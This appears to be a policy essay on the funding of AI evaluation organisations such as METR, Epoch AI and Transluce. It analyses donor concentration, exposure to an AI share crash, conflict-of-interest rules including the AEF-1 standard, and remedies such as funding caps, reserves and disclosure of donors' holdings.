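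METR had net assets of $5.4 million at the end of 2024 and had spent $8.2 million that year, according to ProPublica. At that rate, it could have operated for about eight months if all its income had stopped. The roughly $71 million in commitments it raised in 2026 should have made it much safer.

An evaluator with nine months of reserves may not have enough time to replace a large funder. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety group, who said the field has "effectively one big funder". Coefficient declined the founder's request for $1 million, and the founder used up personal savings waiting through funders' six-month grant cycles, with no contact in between. An evaluator with a strong record would have better prospects, but two such cycles would still take a year, longer than its reserves would last.

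### Why donors may run short together

Many donors' wealth depends on AI share prices, so a crash could reduce most of an evaluator's income at once. TNW, a technology news site, argues that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for auditing AI just when the case for auditing was getting stronger.

Funders' losses also overlapped in 2022. Open Philanthropy's capital had already fallen that year because the stock market, and Meta's shares in particular, had dropped. FTX then failed for unrelated reasons. Karnofsky noted that Meta was a smaller part of Moskovitz and Tuna's portfolio than some people assumed. But Meta, the original source of the couple's wealth, now develops advanced AI too, so their shares in it offer limited protection against an AI crash.

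Donors that look separate can also share a source of money. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund gave Longview Philanthropy $15 million for Longview's own grantmaking. A group with grants from both would have counted two funders, even though some of Longview's money came from FTX.

In October 2026 Austin Chen, a co-founder of the charitable funding platform Manifund, wrote a list of questions for an AI safety strategy summit, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), and collected comments from about five people. The first question is how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading developers are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter's instinct was that the chance was "not that low", and higher than the 10% estimate from Claude, Anthropic's model. Chen also asked how exposed AI safety funding is to such a fall, and suspected that Tallinn, Moskovitz,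 the developers' employees and the OpenAI Foundation are "pretty leveraged into AI".

The damage would depend on how much of each donor's wealth was in AI. If a foundation held 40% of its assets in AI shares, an 80% crash would cost it 32% of its assets. If it had been paying the whole $20 million budget of the evaluator in the example and cut the grant in proportion, the evaluator would lose $6.4 million a year and have a runway of 19 months. If all the foundation's assets were in AI shares, the evaluator would lose $16 million a year and have a runway of less than 8 months.

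Foundations may not cut every grant by the same proportion, though. In 2022 Open Philanthropy raised its bar for funding, which protects the strongest grantees and can leave the others with nothing. A well-regarded evaluator might therefore keep its full grant through a crash, while a newer one with the same donor closes.

If Anthropic's value fell 80% from its October 2026 level, the company would still be worth about $200 billion, more than three times its value in January 2025. Donors who invested in 2021 would still be rich and could keep giving as much as they did before the boom. Evaluators that had hired on the assumption that the boom would last would be in the most trouble. Epoch, for example, plans to triple its capacity with Coefficient's money.

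### Would funding matter less after a crash?

One of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might be fine because money would be worth much less for AI safety then. Another thought that a crash probably implied that AI was much further from improving itself rapidly. If investors pulled out, developers would have less to spend on training and would release new models more slowly, so evaluators would have fewer models to test. Each dollar would also buy more, because developers would no longer be bidding up researchers' salaries.

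This is a good reason to expect a funding crash to be less dangerous than it would be in the middle of a boom, but only if share prices fall because AI has stalled. Chen replied that the government might instead shut down Anthropic in favour of another AI. Donors with Anthropic shares would then lose their money while AI development continued elsewhere. Price competition could have a similar effect if it wiped out developers' profits without making their models less capable.

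A market crash would not necessarily reduce the need to test AI models. In the dot-com crash, the Nasdaq share index fell by almost 80% between 2000 and 2002, but the number of people using the internet kept rising. Models already in use would still be able to hack, so they would still need testing. A developer that was running out of money might also release a model sooner or cut its own safety team, which would make outside testing more valuable.

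Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, within a diversified portfolio, because any gains would increase its capacity in the scenarios where its work matters most. Tallinn defends his own AI investments in a similar way.

The same holdings would make a crash worse for Epoch, because its reserves would shrink as its donors became poorer. Suppose the evaluator in the runway example kept 30% of its $10 million reserve in AI shares. An 80% fall in those shares would cost it $2.4 million. If it then lost a funder worth 70% of its budget, its reserve would last 6.5 months instead of nearly 9. Epoch's *Funders* page gives neither the size of its holdings nor the companies' names, so outsiders can't do this calculation for Epoch or tell whether it owns shares in companies whose models it measures. If it does, it has a direct stake in those companies as well as an indirect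 one through its donors.

### The effects of a cliff that never comes

Fear of losing a funder can change how an evaluator behaves while it is still being funded. Suppose its main grant lasts a year and has an 80% chance of renewal each year, so the chance of still having it in the third year is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. A careful manager might offer a researcher a one-year contract instead of a permanent job, or leave the post empty and add the salary to the reserves. The evaluator then does less testing even if the funder renews every time.

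Uncertainty about future funding also affects potential founders. In a comment on Karnofsky's January 2023 announcement, someone from Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, described it as a barrier. The commenter wanted Open Philanthropy to publish its ranking of past grants so that new groups could judge their chances. People from several organisations, including Rethink Priorities and Lightcone, volunteered to have their own rankings published, whatever they were. Others thought that readers would misunderstand the rankings, or that arguments about them would damage relations between the foundation and its grantees.

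Insecure funding also makes it harder for evaluators to compete on pay. A researcher choosing between an evaluator and a developer will want extra money for the risk that the evaluator closes, and the evaluator can't easily pay more while also building reserves. But a bad financial year doesn't have to affect salaries. Redwood paid its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, about $315,000 in 2024, almost exactly what it paid him in 2023, because it had savings from earlier years.

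The effect on candour is harder to observe. Managers have most reason to avoid annoying a funder in the months before a renewal, especially if the evaluator has little in reserve. They may also hide failed projects from the funder, who then learns less about which work is worth supporting. Losing one funder makes this worse because the others become more important. If an evaluator gets 70% of its income from one funder and 30% from another, and the smaller one leaves, the larger one then provides all of its income.

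Nobody has measured whether evaluators become more cautious as a renewal approaches. Coefficient and Epoch both publish the dates of grants, so researchers could compare the severity of evaluators' reports in the six months before a renewal and the six months after it. Large renewals are rare, so researchers would have to combine data from many evaluators and adjust for how dangerous the models were in each period. Long grants would make the comparison harder, because an evaluator with three years of secure funding has little reason to change its tone until the third year.

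## What can protect evaluators from dependence on their donors?

An evaluator can refuse money that would compromise it, and can arrange the funding it accepts so that losing any one donor would not do much harm. Most of evaluators' published rules are about refusing money. These rules mainly cover AI developers and their staff, and barely cover donors who own shares in developers.

### What evaluators accept

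METR has the strictest rule, accepting no money from AI companies and no gifts made or directed by their employees. FAR.AI accepts paid work but limits income from for-profit developers, and from charities acting for them, to 10% of its revenue (*We are committed to transparency*). It charges developers market rates where practical, so that its donors don't subsidise them. It has turned down contracts that would have restricted its right to publish, but it signs confidentiality agreements that often stop it from discussing tests of unreleased models.

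Epoch AI has done paid or contractual work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and states no limit on such income. Whether it will have full editorial independence is one of six questions it asks when choosing partners. Apollo Research argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and generally asks its clients to pay the market rate. It refuses pay that depends on the outcome and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates.

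Transluce accepts gifts from developers' employees and publishes the total. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from unrestricted donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees, and another 6% came from unrestricted donations from those of OpenAI employees. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves that year, and as of November 2026 it had never carried out a paid evaluation.

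| Evaluator | Money from developers | Gifts from developers' employees | What it publishes about donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None, apart from free use of models | Refused | Many names, no amounts |
| Transluce | Allowed if disclosed; none in 2025 | Allowed | Yearly share of revenue from developers' employees |
| FAR.AI | Up to 10% of revenue | No stated rule | Main supporters' names |
| Epoch AI | Allowed, with no stated limit | No stated rule | Names and nearly all amounts, from $70,000 up |
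| Apollo Research | Payment for evaluations only | No stated rule | No stated rule |

The five evaluators describe their funding without stating a limit on how much of their income may come from one donor. FAR.AI can take no more than a tenth of its revenue from all developers combined, but about nine-tenths of the money it announced for 2025 came from Coefficient Giving. A developer that threatened to cancel a contract would have much less power over FAR.AI than Coefficient Giving has.

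Evaluators also differ in their own investments. Transluce holds no shares in AI developers and no other asset directly tied to their value, whereas Epoch invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. Anthropic has said that an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. If Epoch owns shares in a company it evaluates, it could sell them to meet Anthropic's first condition, but replacing a donor who owns such shares would be much harder.

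### What METR gave up

In 2025 Barnes was still open to METR taking gifts from employees below senior level, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. By late August 2026, METR's page on the donation site Every.org ruled out all gifts from employees. METR explained there that it keeps its evaluations trustworthy by relying on a wide range of independent donors.

The old limit was too high to give much protection. If 49 employees of one developer had each supplied 1% of METR's income, a single report could have offended all of them, and they could all have lost money when the developer's share price fell. Excluding senior staff kept out the people with the most control over METR's access, but junior researchers can own valuable shares too. The limit began to matter more in 2026, when Anthropic let its staff sell shares and many of them had large sums to give.

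It is hard to know how much money METR has given up, because nobody knows what employees would have offered. Under the old rule, they could give almost as much as METR raised from everyone else. If none of the roughly $71 million that METR raised in 2026 came from employees, the upper limit on their donations would have been nearly $71 million more.

Transluce's figures are a better guide. Under METR's present rule, Transluce would have lost 38% of its 2025 revenue. An evaluator with a $20 million budget would lose $7.6 million at that rate, enough to employ 19 researchers at $400,000 each. Barnes described hiring as the main constraint on METR's work and fundraising as one constraint on hiring, so METR probably does less research because of the rule.

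Anthropic's employees can still give to evaluators with looser rules, which can then hire faster than METR. METR's refusal of their donations therefore protects METR, but may do little to reduce the field's reliance on them. Evaluators could avoid this problem by agreeing on a common limit on such donations.

METR's rule also has gaps. As worded, it covers employees but not former employees or investors. Someone who left Anthropic in 2023 with a large shareholding may have more to lose from a critical report than someone who joined last month. Employees' money could also reach METR through pooled funds such as Longview's, because an employee who gives to one without mentioning METR has not directed the gift to METR.

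### Applying the "reasonable person" test to donors

METR already asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew about its staff's conflicts would trust an assessment materially less. The same test would work well for donations. Most people would probably not care if an Anthropic investor had given METR 1% of its income, but many would trust its reviews of Anthropic less if the figure were 40%. Outsiders can't apply this test to METR's donors without knowing how much each one gave.

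METR could solve part of this by publishing donation amounts, as Epoch does, or at least broad ranges. Readers would also need to know roughly how much of each large donor's wealth is in the companies METR assesses, which only the donors can disclose.

### What AEF-1 requires

The main shared standard for evaluators is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it. Transluce received nearly two-fifths of its 2025 revenue from developers' employees, so it has an interest in rules that allow such gifts, though that doesn't make AEF-1 a bad standard.

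AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. Three of its requirements bear on conflicts of interest:

- Under section 2.2, the company whose system is being tested must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- Under section 2.3, evaluators must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy.
- Under section 2.4, they must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. The details include equity stakes and whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

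Transluce's policy, which it wrote to be consistent with section 2.3, shows how recusal can work. Nobody may evaluate a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse, partner or dependant. For other conflicts, Transluce may recuse the person or have someone check the work more closely. When it publishes findings about a model, it discloses any funding from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or their employees.

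The AI Evaluator Forum set out further conditions for embedded evaluators in its open letter of September 2026. The evaluators should keep full editorial control. Their organisations should not belong to AI companies or do other significant business with them, and should not accept any payment or reward that depends on their findings.

A ban on contingent pay prevents the crudest kind of influence, such as a developer offering an extra $1 million for a favourable conclusion. It does little to limit donors' influence, because an evaluator can hope that a satisfied donor will renew a grant even if the grant's terms don't link renewal to the donor's satisfaction.

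### Can donors' stakes go undisclosed?

After Bak-Coleman's first essay criticised the Forum's members for their ties to the AI industry, people involved in the Forum pointed to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman responded on 3 December 2026 with a second essay, arguing that the standard lets evaluators' donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The essay begins with an invented case in which a father invests in an AI company founded by his two children. One of them leaves to start an evaluator, which the father's charity then funds. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would reveal this.

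The sections that Bak-Coleman quotes support the argument. Section 2.2 covers control by the company under test, not by a shareholder's charity. The provision on equity, as Bak-Coleman describes it, concerns stakes in the evaluator, but a nonprofit has no shares. So neither provision covers a gift from an investor in that company. The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could still cover the gift, and an evaluator that volunteered the information would be following the standard. But an evaluator could answer the specific questions truthfully without mentioning the gift.

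Transluce's policy has the same gap. It counts a gift as coming from a developer's employee only if the donor worked for the developer when making the gift, so gifts from former employees and from investors who never worked there don't count. The 32% figure may therefore understate how much of Transluce's money came from people with Anthropic shares. Epoch lists Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences among its funders, and METR lists Schmidt Sciences, but neither organization mentions in its list that Tallinn and Eric Schmidt invested in Anthropic.

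Bak-Coleman is therefore right that these stakes can go undisclosed, although Tallinn's and Schmidt's original investments are public. Their present holdings are not, and the evaluators may not know them either. A rule requiring evaluators to disclose donors' holdings would work only if donors had to report them when they gave.

The Forum had made no known public reply by 5 December, two days after the essay appeared. It could reasonably answer that the general duty already covers donors, but it could remove the doubt by asking whether anyone who supplied more than 5% of the evaluator's income in the past four years holds a significant stake in the developer or a direct competitor. Four years would match the rule at the journal *PNAS*, which, Bak-Coleman notes, treats competing interests as relevant if they arose within 48 months of submission.

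Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. The essay's example is Goodfire. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as an embedded evaluator in November 2026. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from evaluating OpenAI. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

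Transluce, another of OpenAI's four embedded evaluators, is in a similar position. In 2025 it received more than five times as much from Anthropic's employees as from OpenAI's. So half of the organisations OpenAI chose have taken money from its main rival or that rival's staff. Any resulting bias would probably make them too harsh on OpenAI rather than too lenient.

Bak-Coleman cites two American heart associations that let experts with ties to a competing product discuss a recommendation but not vote on it. OpenAI could similarly ask Goodfire and Transluce to gather evidence, but have an evaluator with no connection to Anthropic make the overall judgement. Such an evaluator might be hard to find, since METR's donors also include Anthropic investors.

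### What Coefficient asks of its staff and its donors

Rules for funders could give evaluators some protection from dependence on their donors. Coefficient Giving requires its grant investigators to list family members, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors when these might overlap with their grants. This rule is stricter about friendship than the standard Bak-Coleman describes for evaluators.

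Coefficient also generally discourages its staff from joining the boards of grantees. The 2025 version of its policy, Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, had no section on nonprofit boards. The new section addresses a real problem, because two people from Open Philanthropy had once sat on Redwood's board.

A Coefficient employee who can't politely decline a gift worth more than $50 has to disclose it, but the public summary contains no such requirement for the main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna. They may well have told Coefficient's leaders everything relevant, but readers of Epoch's or Redwood's work can't see any such disclosures.

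The field has so few donors that a handful of statements would fill much of this gap. If Moskovitz and Tuna published the approximate size of their holdings in AI developers, that would cover the largest known funder of Epoch, FAR.AI, Redwood and Apollo. Statements from Tallinn and Schmidt would cover the best-known Anthropic investors among METR's donors.

### Ten donors, two and a half sources of wealth

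Even a complete list of donors can make an evaluator look more independent than it is. If ten donors each provide a tenth of an evaluator's income, its concentration index is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10, which is equivalent to ten effective funders.

Now suppose that six of the ten made their money from shares in the same developer, while the other four made theirs in four unrelated businesses. Grouping the income by source of wealth gives one share of 60% and four of 10%:

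H = 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40

Dividing 1 by 0.40 gives 2.5 effective sources. If the developer's shares lost 80% of their value and the six donors cut their gifts in proportion, the evaluator would lose 48% of its income. If only one donor depended on those shares, the loss would be 8%.

Suppose that 20 Anthropic employees gave equal amounts to make up the 32% of Transluce's income. Counting them separately would add about 0.005 to Transluce's index, while counting them as one source of wealth would add 0.10, or 20 times as much.

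Calculating the index by source of wealth can also exaggerate an evaluator's dependence. Six people with shares in the same company may disagree about an evaluator, and none of them can cancel the others' grants. The index by donor better measures the harm one person's decision could do, while the index by source of wealth better measures exposure to a stock-market crash or a shared financial interest.

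Treating each donor as either dependent on the developer or not is crude as well. Moskovitz, for example, owes most of his wealth to Facebook. A finer version would split each gift in proportion to the donor's assets. If the six donors sold most of their shares until only 40% of their wealth was in the developer, and put the rest into six unrelated investments, the developer would account for 24% of the evaluator's income:

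H = 0.24² + 6 × 0.06² + 4 × 0.1² ≈ 0.12

The evaluator would then have 8.4 effective sources instead of 2.5, with the same donors. Donors who want their grantees to be more independent can therefore help a great deal by selling shares.

### Matching remedies to problems

Each of the usual proposals helps with some of the four worries about donors and does little for the others.

| Remedy | Donors' financial interests | Choice of risks | Shared ideology | Sudden loss of a funder |
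|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on any donor's share | Helps if donors' wealth has different sources | Helps if donors have different priorities | Helps if donors have different outlooks | Strong protection |
| Multi-year unrestricted grants | Pressure comes less often | More freedom between renewals | No effect | Delays the loss |
| Reserves | Easier to resist a threat | Little effect | No effect | Buys time |
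| Blind or pooled giving | Harder to know whom to please | Fund managers choose instead of donors | Depends on the managers | Helps if one donor leaves |
| Disclosure of holdings | Visible, but still there | No effect | No effect | Warns which donors may run short together |

A cap on any one donor's share of income deals most directly with a dominant donor. A 25% cap guarantees at least four effective donors. But an evaluator that adopted a cap immediately could lose most of its income. Epoch's donors other than Coefficient gave it $2.2 million in itemised gifts between 2022 and 2026, so a 50% cap would have let it accept only $2.2 million from Coefficient, for a total of $4.4 million instead of $50.1 million. To keep the $50.1 million total under the cap, Epoch would have had to raise about $23 million more from other donors.

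Epoch would do far less useful work with a tenth of the money, so an immediate cap on the share of its budget from any one funder would do more harm than good. Lowering the cap gradually, say from 90% to 50% over five years, would give Epoch time to find other donors. The cap would also need to count money by its original source. Otherwise a large funder could give half of an evaluator's budget directly and much of the rest through another organisation.

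Longer grants mean fewer renewals, though they don't make funding less concentrated. If evaluators feel the most pressure in the six months before a renewal, one with yearly grants is under that pressure half the time, and one with three-year grants a sixth of the time. An evaluator with several large funders can also arrange for the grants to end in different years, so that it never has to renew all of them at once.

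A three-year grant protects an evaluator only if the funder can't easily cancel it. If Coefficient could cancel the rest of its three-year support for Epoch after a report it disliked, Epoch would in practice have three one-year grants. The grant contract could limit early cancellation to serious reasons, such as fraud or the loss of charitable status.

Reserves are the best protection against a sudden loss of income, but an evaluator that depends on one donor needs very large ones. The evaluator described earlier, which spends $20 million a year, would need $21 million in reserves to survive for 18 months without cutting spending if it lost a donor who provided 70% of its income. If the donor provided 30%, it would need $9 million. An evaluator with $10 million in reserves could already cover the smaller loss, but if it saved $2 million a year, it would need five and a half years to be able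 to cover the larger one.

Saving that much would also leave less money for testing, so reserves work best alongside more varied donors. The evaluator should also avoid keeping its reserves in AI shares, as Epoch does with part of its funds.

With blind giving, donors would send money through an intermediary that withheld their names, so an evaluator's managers would not know whom to please. This could work for hundreds of modest gifts, but managers could easily guess who had sent $20 million, and a donor who wanted influence could tell them. Blind giving would also prevent readers from checking for conflicts of interest, and METR could no longer enforce its own rule on donors unless the intermediary screened them.

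Pooled funds replace dependence on individual donors with dependence on the funds' managers. Pooling also makes it harder to see where the money came from, but a fund could partly make up for this by publishing totals, such as the share that came from Anthropic employees and investors. Transluce already reports gifts from employees this way, without naming anyone.

Disclosing donors' holdings would cost little and would help with several other remedies, since nobody can calculate an index by source of wealth without it. A large donor could give a range rather than an exact figure, stating whether a developer made up less than 5%, 5 to 25% or more than 25% of their wealth. But disclosure would not reduce the donor's interest in the developer, and some wealthy people would probably stop giving rather than reveal even a range. Evaluators could apply the rule only to donors who provide more than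 5% of an evaluator's income, which would exempt most donors and still cover those with real power.

Money from outside philanthropy would also create conflicts of interest. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund that developers would pay for. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. Developers could lobby to weaken a fund they paid for, and a government could cut the budget of an evaluator that embarrassed it.

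### Would the new AI fortunes diversify funding?

Employees and founders of Anthropic and OpenAI could soon become some of the field's largest donors. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI safety groups that depend on wealth from Anthropic will become less able to say that Anthropic should be constrained, even if the company is behaving well. It compares them to a research institute funded by the drug company whose products it evaluates. The essay attributes this problem to how institutions are designed, not to anyone's dishonesty.

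The comparison is a little too strong, because hundreds of employees giving separately can't act like one company. The new money could also make the field less dependent on Coefficient, depending on what one counts.

In 2025 Coefficient gave about $400 million in AI safety grants, and the other main philanthropic funders gave about $150 million. Suppose new donors added $550 million a year, all from Anthropic shares, and every donor except Coefficient was small. The effective number of funders would change as follows.

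| What is counted | 2025 | With the new donors |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Sources of wealth | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Decision-makers, if the new donors all follow Coefficient's advice | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The number of donors would rise sharply. If donors are grouped by the source of their wealth, funding would still become somewhat more diverse, mainly because it is so concentrated now. This grouping probably overstates the improvement, since some existing donors also own Anthropic shares. But if the new donors all let Coefficient choose their grants, it would direct 86% of the money, compared with 73% in 2025.

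The new donors' choice of adviser may therefore matter as much as the source of their wealth. If they used several grantmakers with different views, an evaluator that one rejected could apply to another. Some employees have seen their company's problems from the inside, and may also want tougher outside checks on it than investors do.

Donors could go further by giving an evaluator an endowment, a fund that pays for its work from investment returns. They could not withdraw the money after a critical report. An evaluator that spends $20 million a year and withdraws 4% of its endowment annually would need about $500 million, less than half a percent of what Anthropic's founders have pledged. If the donors gave Anthropic shares, and trustees with no ties to the company immediately sold them and bought a broad mix of investments, a later fall in Anthropic's share price would do the evaluator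 little harm.

METR could not accept such a gift from Anthropic's founders under its present rule, and many people would distrust an evaluator that did. An evaluator with a permanent income could also do poor work for years without losing any money. Donors could reduce that risk by funding the evaluator for ten years instead, which would cost at most $200 million at the same level of spending. Somebody would then have to judge its work before it received more money.
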